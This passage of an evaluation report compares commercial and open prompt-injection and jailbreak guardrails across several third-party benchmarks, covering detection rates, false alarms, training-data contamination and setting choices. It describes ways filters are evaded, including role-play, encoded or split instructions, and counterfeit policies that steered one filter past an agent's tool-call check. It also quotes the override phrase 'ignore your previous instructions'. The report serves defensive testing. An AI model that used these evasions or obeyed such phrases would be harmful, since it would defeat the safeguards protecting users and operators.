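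Unit 42 then switched off the input filters to test the output filters, which check the model's answers. The model itself refused or answered safely in 109 of the 123 cases, which left 14 harmful answers for each output filter to catch. Platform 1 caught 9, Platform 2 caught 13 and Platform 3 caught 8. The answers that got through included hacking advice that the user had requested on behalf of a government agency, and short stories explaining insider trading. Platform 2 missed only a script for permanently deleting files, which the user had requested in a prompt padded with unrelated technical terms.

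Fourteen answers are too few for a reliable ranking of output filters. Elsewhere in the post, Unit 42 reports only two, one and zero blocks by the output filters. Those lower counts seem to cover only attacks that the input filter had missed, which left few for the output filters to block.

Platform 1's input filter missed nearly half of the 123 attacks, but only five of the missed prompts, about 4% of all the attacks, led to a harmful answer. None did on the other two platforms. These low numbers are mostly due to the model's own caution, so a customer who uses the same filter with a less cautious model should expect more harmful answers.

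Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products, and the post promotes them at the beginning and the end. A finding that the platforms' own filters let attacks through helps to sell an extra layer of security. Unit 42 says it hid the platforms' names to stay impartial, but without the names, customers can't tell which results apply to them and the platforms' owners can't easily dispute the findings.

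### Bedrock in first place and in last

Two firms that help other companies build or secure AI systems compared cloud guardrails at default settings and got opposite results for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails.

The consultancy Wavestone tested nine products for its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. It used each product in its most basic configuration, on a public set of prompts, about a third of them malicious. The filters from AWS, Microsoft and Google all had an F1 above 0.80. AWS's Bedrock blocked the most attacks of the three. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety never flagged a legitimate prompt, so its precision was 100%, and an F1 above 0.80 means that it caught more than two-thirds of the attacks.

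Three other products failed to distinguish between prompts. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and a product from Guardrails AI flagged every prompt, while LLM Guard, an open-source tool from ProtectAI, flagged none. On this mix of prompts, a filter that flags everything gets an F1 score of about 0.50, and one that flags nothing gets zero.

Wavestone also attacked the three cloud filters with Promptfoo, a program that generates jailbreaks and injections automatically. Each filter blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks. The attacks were probably too easy to separate the products, since the results were so close. The test setup also included a language model, Gemma 2 9B, whose refusals would have raised the figures if Promptfoo counted them as blocks.

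In June 2026, the European AI company ML6 published *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), which compared four products on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful. The prompts came from the company's experience of attacking AI systems, from typical business conversations and from suggestions by Dutch-speaking engineers. All four products ran at default or nearly default settings.

| Product | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
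|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 0.845 |
| Google Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 76.3% | 0.802 |
| Azure Content Safety with Prompt Shields | 63.8% | 10.9% | 77.6% | 0.700 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 73.7% | 0.453 |

Cisco's first place doesn't depend much on the choice of metric. It caught more attacks than Azure with fewer false alarms. It caught about as many as Google, which wrongly flagged some 3,300 more of the roughly 50,000 benign prompts than Cisco did. Only AWS Bedrock had a lower false-positive rate, by two percentage points, but it missed two-thirds of the attacks. Its F1 was lower than the 0.54 that a filter would get by flagging every prompt.

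Both firms used default settings, so a difference in sensitivity probably doesn't explain why Bedrock came first in one test and last in the other. Language is a better explanation, because Bedrock's Classic tier doesn't support Dutch, though Sendín doesn't say which tier ML6 used. Bedrock also did badly in Dutch in Alice's test. Sendín's result is therefore much more relevant to Dutch-speaking customers than Wavestone's, while the reverse is true for English speakers.

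Dutch text can also cause false alarms. Sendín gives the example of "hoe", the Dutch word for "how", which may trigger a filter made for English. That word could appear in a large share of the questions sent to a Dutch support chatbot.

Wavestone recommends configuring guardrails for each use, which is work a consultancy can sell. ML6 also builds AI systems for clients. Sendín's biography below the article lists industry collaborations with organisations "including Cisco", whose product came first. Sendín doesn't explain in the article what the collaboration involved. The collaboration isn't evidence that the test was biased, but Sendín should have mentioned it beside the results, particularly because ML6 wrote the prompts itself.

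### The Edinburgh test

*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025), from the University of Edinburgh, is the only academic comparison in this report that includes several commercial products. Palit and Woods found 13 guardrail tools on the market in the summer of 2024 and tested seven, three of them commercial: Lakera Guard, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and a product from CalypsoAI. For comparison, they also asked a general language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify each prompt.

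The researchers wrote and generated 500 prompts, of which 379 were attacks. Many of the attacks targeted one of four imaginary applications, including a French translator and a personal finance assistant. They ran the tools on each prompt alone, and then with the application's system prompt in front of it. They also used 662 prompts from a public dataset by the company Deepset. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

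| Tool | Prompt alone | With system prompt | Deepset data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% / 5.7% | 70.9% / 14.0% | 70.7% / 0.7% |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% / 12.3% | 56.2% / 36.3% | 41.4% / 1.0% |
| Prompt Shields | 36.4% / 6.6% | 48.0% / 7.4% | 38.9% / 0.0% |
| CalypsoAI | 30.0% / 8.2% | 31.9% / 9.9% | 44.4% / 7.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.9% / 43.8% | 98.9% / 85.9% | 95.0% / 43.1% |

Palit and Woods name Lakera Guard and LLM Guard as the best tools overall. Lakera's detection rate was far below the 98% that Check Point advertised about a year later, and its false-positive rate was above the advertised 0.5% in all three tests. The product may have improved by then. The attacks also included encoded text, deliberate misspellings and requests for toxic content, which Check Point's test may not have covered.

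GPT-3.5 had the highest F1 on the 500 prompts, at 0.90 without the system prompt, although it wrongly flagged 44% of the benign ones. More than three-quarters of the prompts were attacks, so flagging every prompt would have scored 0.86. Palit and Woods point out this weakness and call the model unusable as a filter.

The researchers are less careful about the Deepset results. They write that all the tools detected more there, perhaps because the attacks were simpler or the vendors had trained on this public dataset. Accuracy rose for all the tools, but the detection rate did not. LLM Guard's accuracy rose from 67% to 76% compared with the prompt-only test, while its detection rate fell from 60% to 41%. Benign prompts make up 60% of the Deepset data and only 24% of the researchers' own, so a filter that rarely flags prompts gets more verdicts right on Deepset even if it misses more attacks.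 Lakera's detection rate did rise, by 21 points, and the researchers' explanations may apply to it.

The results also depended heavily on the program that generated the attacks. With the system prompt included, Lakera caught every attack from Garak, a tool that tries known jailbreaks and encodings. But Lakera missed 83% of the attacks from PromptMap, which include misspelled words and instructions to visit outside websites. CalypsoAI missed every PromptMap attack. A different mix of attacks from the two programs could have changed Lakera's overall score by tens of points.

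One conclusion in the paper looks wrong. Palit and Woods write that GPT-3.5 stopped none of the handwritten attacks when it saw the system prompt. Judging by the percentages in the paper, 81 of the 379 attacks were handwritten, so missing all of them would limit the overall detection rate to 79%, but the paper reports 98.9%.

The researchers declared no commercial interest in any of the tools. Lakera gave them free access to its product, which did best among the commercial ones. The free access and the result may simply mean that Lakera had a good product and wasn't worried about having it tested.

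### Jev, a model built for decisions

Some outside tests cover a newer kind of filter. TypeSafe AI launched Jev in September 2026. *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs that's 193x faster* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a model for evaluating statements and making decisions inside software. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't hold conversations. Developers can use it in a guardrail in place of a general language model, and the promised gains in speed and cost would make it practical to check far more text.

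*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compared Jev with guardrails from Red Hat, a software company, on safety, cost and latency. Red Hat published the comparison and has an interest in the outcome. Three weeks earlier, it had published *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Geada, 2026), a guide to running one of the established guardrails on a platform that Red Hat sells. Geada also co-authored the comparison.

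In *Jev as a judge*, a study for Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026) evaluated how well Jev detects prompt injections. They also steered its decisions with fake versions of the rules that tell the model how to classify a text. This got them past a check in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, that is meant to hold back risky tool calls.

A filter misled by a counterfeit policy still performs its check, but by the attacker's rules. Wang and colleagues looked for a different failure, in which a filter obeys an injected instruction instead of performing its check, and did not find it in their guardrails. A detection rate measured on ordinary injections would not reveal a filter's weakness to counterfeit policies.

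Datadog also has a competing product, AI Guard, which it says uses a language model as a judge to screen prompts, responses and tool calls. The demonstration is easier to trust than a ranking would be, because others can try a counterfeit policy on Jev themselves.

### Where the rankings agree and reverse

The next table collects results for products that appear in more than one outside comparison. Unit 42's results can't be included because Unit 42 doesn't name the platforms it tested.

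| Product | Test | Settings | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Wavestone | default | highest of the three cloud filters | not given in the text | above 0.80 |
| Bedrock | Sendín, Dutch | default or near | 32.7% | 6.9% | 0.45 |
| Microsoft | Palit and Woods, prompt alone | not stated | 36.4% | 6.6% | 0.53 |
| Microsoft | Palit and Woods, with system prompt | not stated | 48.0% | 7.4% | 0.64 |
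| Microsoft | Palit and Woods, Deepset data | not stated | 38.9% | 0.0% | 0.56 |
| Microsoft | Wavestone | default | above 67% (calculated) | 0% | above 0.80 |
| Microsoft | Sendín, Dutch | default or near | 63.8% | 10.9% | 0.70 |
| Google | Wavestone | default | not given in the text | not given in the text | above 0.80 |
| Google | Sendín, Dutch | default or near | 84.6% | 15.5% | 0.80 |
| LLM Guard | Palit and Woods, prompt alone | not stated | 60.4% | 12.3% | 0.74 |
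| LLM Guard | Wavestone | default | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The Microsoft rows cover different products. Palit and Woods tested only Prompt Shields, which filters prompt attacks. Sendín combined it with Content Safety, which filters harmful material, and Wavestone names only Content Safety. An attack that asks for something violent can trigger the harm filter even if the attack filter misses it, so the combination should catch more. This probably explains some of the gap between 36% and 64%.

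Palit and Woods, who had no product to promote, measured detection rates for Prompt Shields not far above the 27% to 33% that three rival vendors found. This makes it even less likely that the vendors' low figures came from unfair tests. Lakera also ranked above Microsoft in all three Edinburgh tests and in DKnownAI's comparison.

Wavestone found that Bedrock blocked more attacks than Microsoft but that Microsoft raised fewer false alarms, while Sendín found the reverse on both counts. Google caught more attacks than Microsoft in Sendín's test and in NeuralTrust's October comparison, but far fewer in GuardionAI's. Sensitivity settings don't obviously explain any of these reversals, since Wavestone and Sendín both used the default settings and GuardionAI used medium to medium-high.

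LLM Guard caught 60% of attacks in one test, 41% in another and none in Wavestone's. The most likely reason for the zero is that something was switched off or misconfigured. Wavestone's result is therefore little evidence of how well LLM Guard's detector works, but it's a useful warning to anyone who plans to install the tool without changing its settings.

### How much tuning could change

Vendors can object that a test at default settings understates what a properly configured product can do, since they tell customers to adjust the product first. NVIDIA advises designing each NeMo Guardrails configuration around well-defined policies and then measuring how many conversations comply with them. Datadog suggests changing AI Guard's sensitivity threshold in a test area and watching how the detections change.

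This objection is convincing for NeMo Guardrails, which is a kit for building guardrails and needs rules from the customer. It flagged everything in Wavestone's test because nobody had supplied those rules. No competent customer would deploy that configuration, so the result shouldn't count against a finished system built with the kit.

The evidence on hosted filters is mixed. NeuralTrust's July test supports the vendors, since moving Bedrock from its least to its most sensitive setting raised detection by 29 points and added hardly any false alarms. Wavestone tested every sensitivity level of Bedrock and Google's Model Armor. In both, higher sensitivity caught more attacks but also blocked more benign prompts, and even the lowest level stopped most of the attacks.

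Platform 1 missed nearly half the attacks in Unit 42's test even at its strictest setting, so customers couldn't have caught more by making it more sensitive. They could have written lists of forbidden phrases, which all three platforms allow, but role-play attacks are hard to stop this way because the wording changes each time. Platform 3 was also tested at its strictest setting. A looser one would probably have prevented many of its 131 false alarms, but Unit 42 didn't measure how many attacks it would then have missed.

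Setting names can also mislead someone repeating such a test. Unit 42 writes that the strictest level is commonly called "Low", meaning low tolerance for risk, but on Bedrock a low filter strength is the most permissive setting apart from none. A tester who chose "low" everywhere would compare some products at their strictest with others near their loosest.

The text that a developer sends to the filter can matter as much as the threshold. When Palit and Woods included the system prompt, Microsoft's detection rate rose by nearly 12 points and its false-positive rate by less than one. Lakera's detection rate rose by 21 points, but its false-positive rate more than doubled. LLM Guard's detection rate fell, and its false-positive rate tripled to 36%. Advice on tuning therefore has to be specific to each product.

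No outside tester set all the products to the same false-positive rate, although Constellation Network tried to do so when it compared its own filter with others. In Sendín's test, AWS's Bedrock flagged 6.9% of benign prompts and Cisco's product flagged 8.9%. Raising Bedrock's sensitivity until it also flagged 8.9% would have shown how much of Cisco's 52-point lead came from the difference in settings. Two more points of false alarms would be very unlikely to close a gap that large, but they might shrink it.

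Tests at default settings are useful because many customers never change those settings, and they are the one configuration the vendor chose. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, also tested Lakera's product at its default settings, listing it under "default policy". A vendor that considers its default unrepresentative could publish the settings it recommends for testing and the false-positive rate to expect.

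Some vendors also object to the test data. HiddenLayer's *evaluating prompt injection datasets* calls static public collections a helpful starting point but criticises their limitations. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it has a reason to discourage buyers from relying on simple public tests. Kumar and Sendín wrote their own prompts instead of using public datasets, which makes their results harder for others to check.

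### Getting access to the products

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) described the effectiveness of guardrails on the market as largely unverified, because an earlier independent benchmark had covered mainly open models from IBM and Meta. One cause is that commercial products are hard to examine. Of the nine commercial vendors Palit and Woods identified, only four offered a trial, and several published so little documentation that the researchers had to work out the products' features from press releases.

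This probably makes the published results look better than the market as a whole, because vendors that expect to do badly have more reason to refuse a trial. The products outsiders have tested either come from makers that welcomed the attention, such as Lakera, or are available to anyone with a cloud account, such as the filters from AWS, Microsoft and Google. Kumar's test included Pangea because TrueFoundry had already connected the product to its gateway.

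Some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Palit and Woods don't mention such a term. They attribute the gaps in their study to vendors that did not respond, and suggest working with an organisation that vendors would find harder to ignore, such as MITRE, a non-profit that already evaluates other security products.

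## Why a score on one test set fails to predict another

Even a product that anyone can test may get very different scores from different testers. Open detectors help explain why, because researchers can run identical copies on different tests, and a few developers also publish their training data. One example is ProtectAI v2, the second version of that company's open detector. Liu and Fomin tested it at its default threshold, as did Akhi in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) and Mozilla.ai in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025).

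| Test | Tester | Attacks detected | Benign texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts, many encoded or split into pieces | Akhi | 91.6% | 2.6% |
| Tool results from AgentDojo | Liu | 58.6% | 20.0% |
| Emails from BIPIA | Mozilla.ai | 58% | about 25% |
| Prompts from a public Deepset dataset | Akhi | 36.7% | 0% |
| Emails, tables and code from BIPIA | Liu | 9.0% | 12.6% |
| Indirect injections from several datasets | Fomin | 8% | 4.2% |
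| Tables from BIPIA | Mozilla.ai | 4% | about 25% |

The same detector at the same threshold caught 92% of the attacks in one test and 4% in another. In Mozilla.ai's test with tables, it flagged benign texts about six times as often as attacks. Both rates in the top row and the false-positive rates for Mozilla.ai's tests are derived from other published figures.

### How Liu tested fifteen detectors

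To test whether benchmark scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent, Liu needed tool results that were certain to be benign. AgentDojo includes the tool calls that solve each of its user tasks. Liu ran those calls, without a language model, in a copy of the environment that contained no attacks. The 97 tasks produced 339 benign results.

To identify the injected results, Liu put an attack in every place the benchmark allows one and compared the output with the clean run. Liu had first tried the simpler method of searching for the attack's text, but AgentDojo adds line breaks to long text when it formats a result, so the search labelled every result containing one common attack as benign. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

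τ-bench simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. Its 675 tasks gave Liu 1,533 benign results. The benchmark has no attacks of its own, so Liu added some to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. The 62 attack instructions came from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and produced 584 injected results.

BIPIA contains emails, tables and answers to programming questions, with attacks inserted at the start, middle or end of the text. Liu used 1,200 benign texts and 2,435 with injected attacks.

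The fifteen detectors date from 2023 to 2026 and have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Liu also tried two general language models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, as judges that could read the user's request. The table below gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark, and its last two columns give false positives at the default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo, detected | τ-bench, detected | BIPIA, detected | AgentDojo, false alarms | τ-bench, false alarms |
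|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
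| ProtectAI v1 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5 as judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | not given | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | not given | 5.4% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo, where it missed 98% of injections at this false-positive rate. Prismor and Sheltron roughly swapped ranks between the two agent benchmarks.

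Liu compared the full rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the number of detector pairs in the same order on both benchmarks, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The 15 detectors form 105 pairs, of which BIPIA and AgentDojo put 53 in the same order and 52 in opposite orders, so the correlation is 0.01. Leaving out PIGuard raises it only to 0.12, so that detector alone doesn't explain the low correlation.

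The correlation between scores is 0.28 for AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 for BIPIA and τ-bench. With so few detectors, these correlations are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but a moderate real correlation could also have gone undetected. Horizon-Labs came first on both agent benchmarks, so a score on one has some value as a guide to the other.

Liu lists 585 benign results for AgentDojo, but these are evidently the same 195 counted once for each of three attack templates. A 1% false-positive rate therefore allows about two distinct false alarms, and one odd record can move the threshold a long way. This is why the detection rate of the judge built on Llama 3.1 has a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard's fall is too large for the small number of benign texts to explain. Even at its default threshold, it caught fewer attacks on AgentDojo than on BIPIA (73.1% against 92.6%)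 and raised far more false alarms (20.0% against 0.2%).

The benchmarks also differ in what the attacks are designed to do. Every AgentDojo injection is designed to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. Some BIPIA attacks are designed only to make the assistant do an unrelated, harmless task, and others to change how it answers, for example by reversing the text. PIGuard caught 93% of the unrelated-task attacks. Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge in Liu's breakdown caught more than 20%.

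The judge built on Qwen2.5 caught more than 60% of the attacks on code but only 1% of those that changed the answer. Liu had instructed it to look for actions or tasks the user hadn't requested, so it may not have classified an altered answer as an attack. Liu didn't try other instructions.

### False alarms on tool results

False-positive rates were more consistent. Liu found a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks at default thresholds. Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged less than 1% of tool results on each benchmark, while ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% on one and 67% on the other. Prismor was an exception, flagging 6.5% and 46.2%.

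False-positive rates on ordinary prose poorly predicted the rates on tool results. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so a developer who tested it on prose would have expected almost no false positives on tool results. Qualifire Sentinel showed the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of ordinary text but only 0.9% of AgentDojo's tool results and none of τ-bench's.

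Much of the difference in scores comes from formatting. AgentDojo returns its records in YAML, a format that puts a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its detection rate hardly changed. This didn't solve PIGuard's main problem, which is that it still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Sheltron accepts a label for where a text came from. Labelling τ-bench's records as tool results instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%, so two testers could publish opposite verdicts on the product because of this one setting.

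### What was in the training data

Liu searched PIGuard's public training data for text from the benchmarks. The data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with and without attacks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data includes 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks in the training half, and none from the test half.

The 95.1% in the table covers only attacks from the test half. The figure for both halves is 97.9%, so leaving out the copied attacks made little difference. PIGuard's developers trained on one half and kept the other for tests, which is normal practice. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator, and testers insert them into the same kinds of email and table, so the score mostly measures performance on material similar to the training data. The training data also includes 31% of BIPIA's clean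 emails. Liu doesn't mention removing these from the test, and they may have helped keep false alarms down.

InjecAgent allowed a more direct test of whether a detector does better on attacks whose wording is in its training data. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts, typically 178 characters long, and never inside a tool result. In the τ-bench test, all 62 appeared inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the nine new attacks. It did no better on the attacks it was trained on, though nine new attacks are too few to rule out a small benefit.

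Five public datasets used to train Horizon-Labs, by contrast, contain documents and tool results with planted instructions, the form of text an agent's detector has to screen. Liu searched these datasets and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks or InjecAgent.

From this, Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than overlap in attack wording. The results support this, but only two developers had published enough data to check, and their detectors differ in other ways. The search also looked only for exact copies, so it would have missed paraphrases. Prompt Guard 2 is a partial exception, because its model card mentions no training on agent data, yet the larger version caught 69.4% of AgentDojo's injections. One possible reason is that AgentDojo's attacks contain open commands to the model, such as "ignore your previous instructions". Those commands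 resemble the attacks that people type into chatbots, so a detector trained on typed attacks may recognise their general style inside a tool result, even if exact wording doesn't matter.

The study has other limits. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidier records than real tools return, and hiding the attacks elsewhere in τ-bench could have favoured different detectors. Even the judges were small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

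### Detectors that learn the source of a text

Fomin's experiments show how a detector can score well without learning much about attacks. Fomin trained probes on 18 datasets. A probe on one Llama model had an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

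Several of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign texts, so a probe can often classify a text correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. The datasets are easy to tell apart, since a separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy. The drop also appeared on datasets that mix attacks and benign texts, so single-class datasets don't fully explain it. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

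Akhi varied the training data in an experiment with 5,441 synthetic prompts and the same base model that ProtectAI's detectors use. When the test contained the same types of attack as the training data, accuracy was 100%. When Akhi kept three types out of training (encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages), accuracy fell to 75.5%. Flagging every prompt would have scored 66.0% on that test.

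Training on four times as many prompts of the types already in the training data made no clear difference. Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those two attack types and benign prompts. The improvement held when the test attacks used encodings and phrases missing from the 24 examples.

Those 24 examples also made the detector flag more harmless encoded text. Akhi tested it on another 200 prompts in new encoded and split formats, half of them harmless. Detection of encoded attacks rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded texts that passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The detector had learned to treat encoding itself as an attack. A vendor whose benchmark had no harmless encoded text would have seen only the improvement.

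### Young's public and new prompts

Content classifiers can also do much worse on new material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a business or research setting. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database.

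Young compared accuracy on the two sets, but accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. The last column shows the estimated effect of this difference, calculated by applying each model's overall error rates to the two mixes.

| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Fall in points | Fall expected from the mix alone |
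|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3.4 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 15.6 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 |
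| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 |

The mix accounts for nearly all of the fall for the larger Llama Guard, which caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in each set. It accounts for almost none of the fall for Qwen3Guard, the most accurate model overall, whose detection rate dropped from about 90% on the public prompts to about a third on the new ones.

Young suggests that training on public benchmarks may be the cause, but accepts that the results can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder. Across all models, the error rate on prompts with a business setting was 96.8%. Some prompts are also debatable as examples of harmful requests, since a trainer could reasonably ask which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Testing the models on harmful requests from public sources, reworded but similar in difficulty, would separate the two explanations better.

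Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 ranks best by that measure, although it classified only about half of all harmful prompts correctly. A small drop doesn't show that a guardrail is accurate, since random guessing would have no drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 also answered harmful requests instead of classifying them in 11.1% of its responses, and Nemotron did so in 13.6%. Young found these cases by searching automatically for long, conversational replies and checking a sample by hand. Wang and colleagues had looked for a similar failure and found none, so it may depend on the model and the prompts.

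The instructions given to a model can also change its score. Across seven instruction templates, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy on the same 1,445 prompts ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's stayed within one point. Young proposes that models with steadier scores may do better on new attacks. Qwen3Guard doesn't fit this proposal well, since it was the steadiest model but had the largest fall in score.

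### Contaminated scores in a public registry

Contamination is overlap between a detector's training data and its test data. Exact copies are the easiest kind to find. Paraphrases and new texts from the generator that made the training examples can also inflate a score, but a simple search will miss them.

Mozilla.ai keeps a registry of scores for any-guardrail, its toolkit for running many guardrails through one interface. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the registry puts a warning sign on scores with known contamination. It also tags each score as "published" if it was copied from another source, such as the developer's model card, or "measured" if it comes from a run of test software whose version the registry names.

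The entry for a detector from the company Deepset, on the page *Deepset*, shows what the sign adds. All five scores are measured.

| Test | Metric | Result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset's own prompts | F1 | 0.99 | yes |
| BIPIA tables | F1 | 0.88 | no |
| BIPIA emails | F1 | 0.78 | no |
| Attacks from Gandalf | Detection rate | 88.4% | no |
| NotInject: harmless prompts with words typical of attacks | False-positive rate | 70.5% | no |

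The F1 of 0.99 probably represents a single mistake. Akhi ran the same detector on the 116 test prompts in Deepset's dataset and got the same F1, with one of 60 attacks missed and no false alarms. Deepset trained the detector on the other part of that dataset. On other data, the detector flags far too many benign texts. Liu excluded it because it flagged every excerpt from software documentation, and in Akhi's main test it wrongly flagged 332 of 418 benign prompts. The two BIPIA scores look respectable only because F1 doesn't show the false alarm rate separately. According to Mozilla.ai's precision and recall figures, the detector caught every attack there but wrongly flagged more than half of the benign texts.

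A score can be contaminated even if the registry shows no warning beside it. The registry's page for *PIGuard* has a warning beside NotInject, which PIGuard's developers created, but none beside its F1 of 0.86 on BIPIA emails and 0.91 on BIPIA tables. Liu found hundreds of BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. Mozilla.ai had said in its 2025 comparison that none of the detectors it tested was built to detect indirect injection, and concluded that PIGuard "performed admirably".

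That comparison also placed its attacks inside emails and tables but took its benign examples from an unrelated dataset of prompts, so a detector could score well by flagging anything that looked like an email. It does show that a score can depend on where the attacks are placed, since a detector called Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails and 2% of those in tables.

Developers could publish how much their training data overlaps with each test set, which is more useful than a yes-or-no mark. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper about a new guardrail model, gives minimum training overlaps of 3.2% to 27.1% for four tests in a footnote to its results. A company could publish such figures for a closed product without revealing any training text.

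### Closed commercial services

Nobody outside a vendor can search a closed product's training data as Liu searched PIGuard's. The registry's pages *Lakera Guard* and *Azure Prompt Shields* contain no benchmark results, and the Lakera page wrongly names Cisco, instead of Check Point, as the company's buyer. Shire and Kim note that even open detectors' model cards often report scores on private test sets, which outsiders can't check.

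Neither Liu nor Young tested a commercial service, so the results for open detectors are not evidence that any commercial service has a contaminated score or would fail on new attacks. Young left out commercial services because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Hosted products may use larger models, and vendors can retrain them often on attacks against real customers. Some vendors may also train on agents' tool results, which would help if Liu is right about the form of training inputs.

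The open detectors show why a high benchmark score alone is weak evidence. A detector could score well because it detects attacks well in general, or because it was trained on that benchmark or similar material, and an outsider can't tell which. Vendors can download BIPIA or Deepset's prompts as easily as researchers can. Bedrock's detection rates varied widely across vendors' tests, which fits the same pattern, though the tests also differed in languages and settings.

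A customer can avoid this problem by testing with recent, unpublished text from the application that the guardrail will protect, including tool results in their real format. But if the vendor trains on its customers' traffic, as NeuralTrust does, the product could score higher on the same prompts a few months later without a matching improvement on other attacks.

Some customers can't inspect their own traffic because they have promised users that no person will read it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) addresses this case. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a closed guardrail, and they say that benchmark results may be a poor estimate of performance in use. In their method, a second model reads each text and the guardrail's verdict, then predicts whether the verdict is right. It is trained on public, labelled datasets, so nobody has to read private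 messages.

They tested the second model on three open guardrails as stand-ins for closed ones, each time on a dataset left out of its training examples. IBM's Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time, averaged over 13 datasets, and the best version of the second model correctly judged 84% of its verdicts as right or wrong. For Qwen3Guard, the version with the best average was more accurate on only six of the 13 datasets than assuming the guardrail was always right. The second model's accuracy also depends on the dataset, and a customer who can't read the traffic cannot directly measure its accuracy on that traffic.

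## Detection rates against attackers who adapt

Text from a customer's own application is a good test of everyday performance, but it contains only attacks that people have already sent. An attacker whose message fails can revise it and try again. Static tests leave this out because they send each attack once, as written. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. *BrowseSafe++* describes an adaptive test for browser agents that resets the simulated environment to the same state before each attempt and defines a successful attack in advance.

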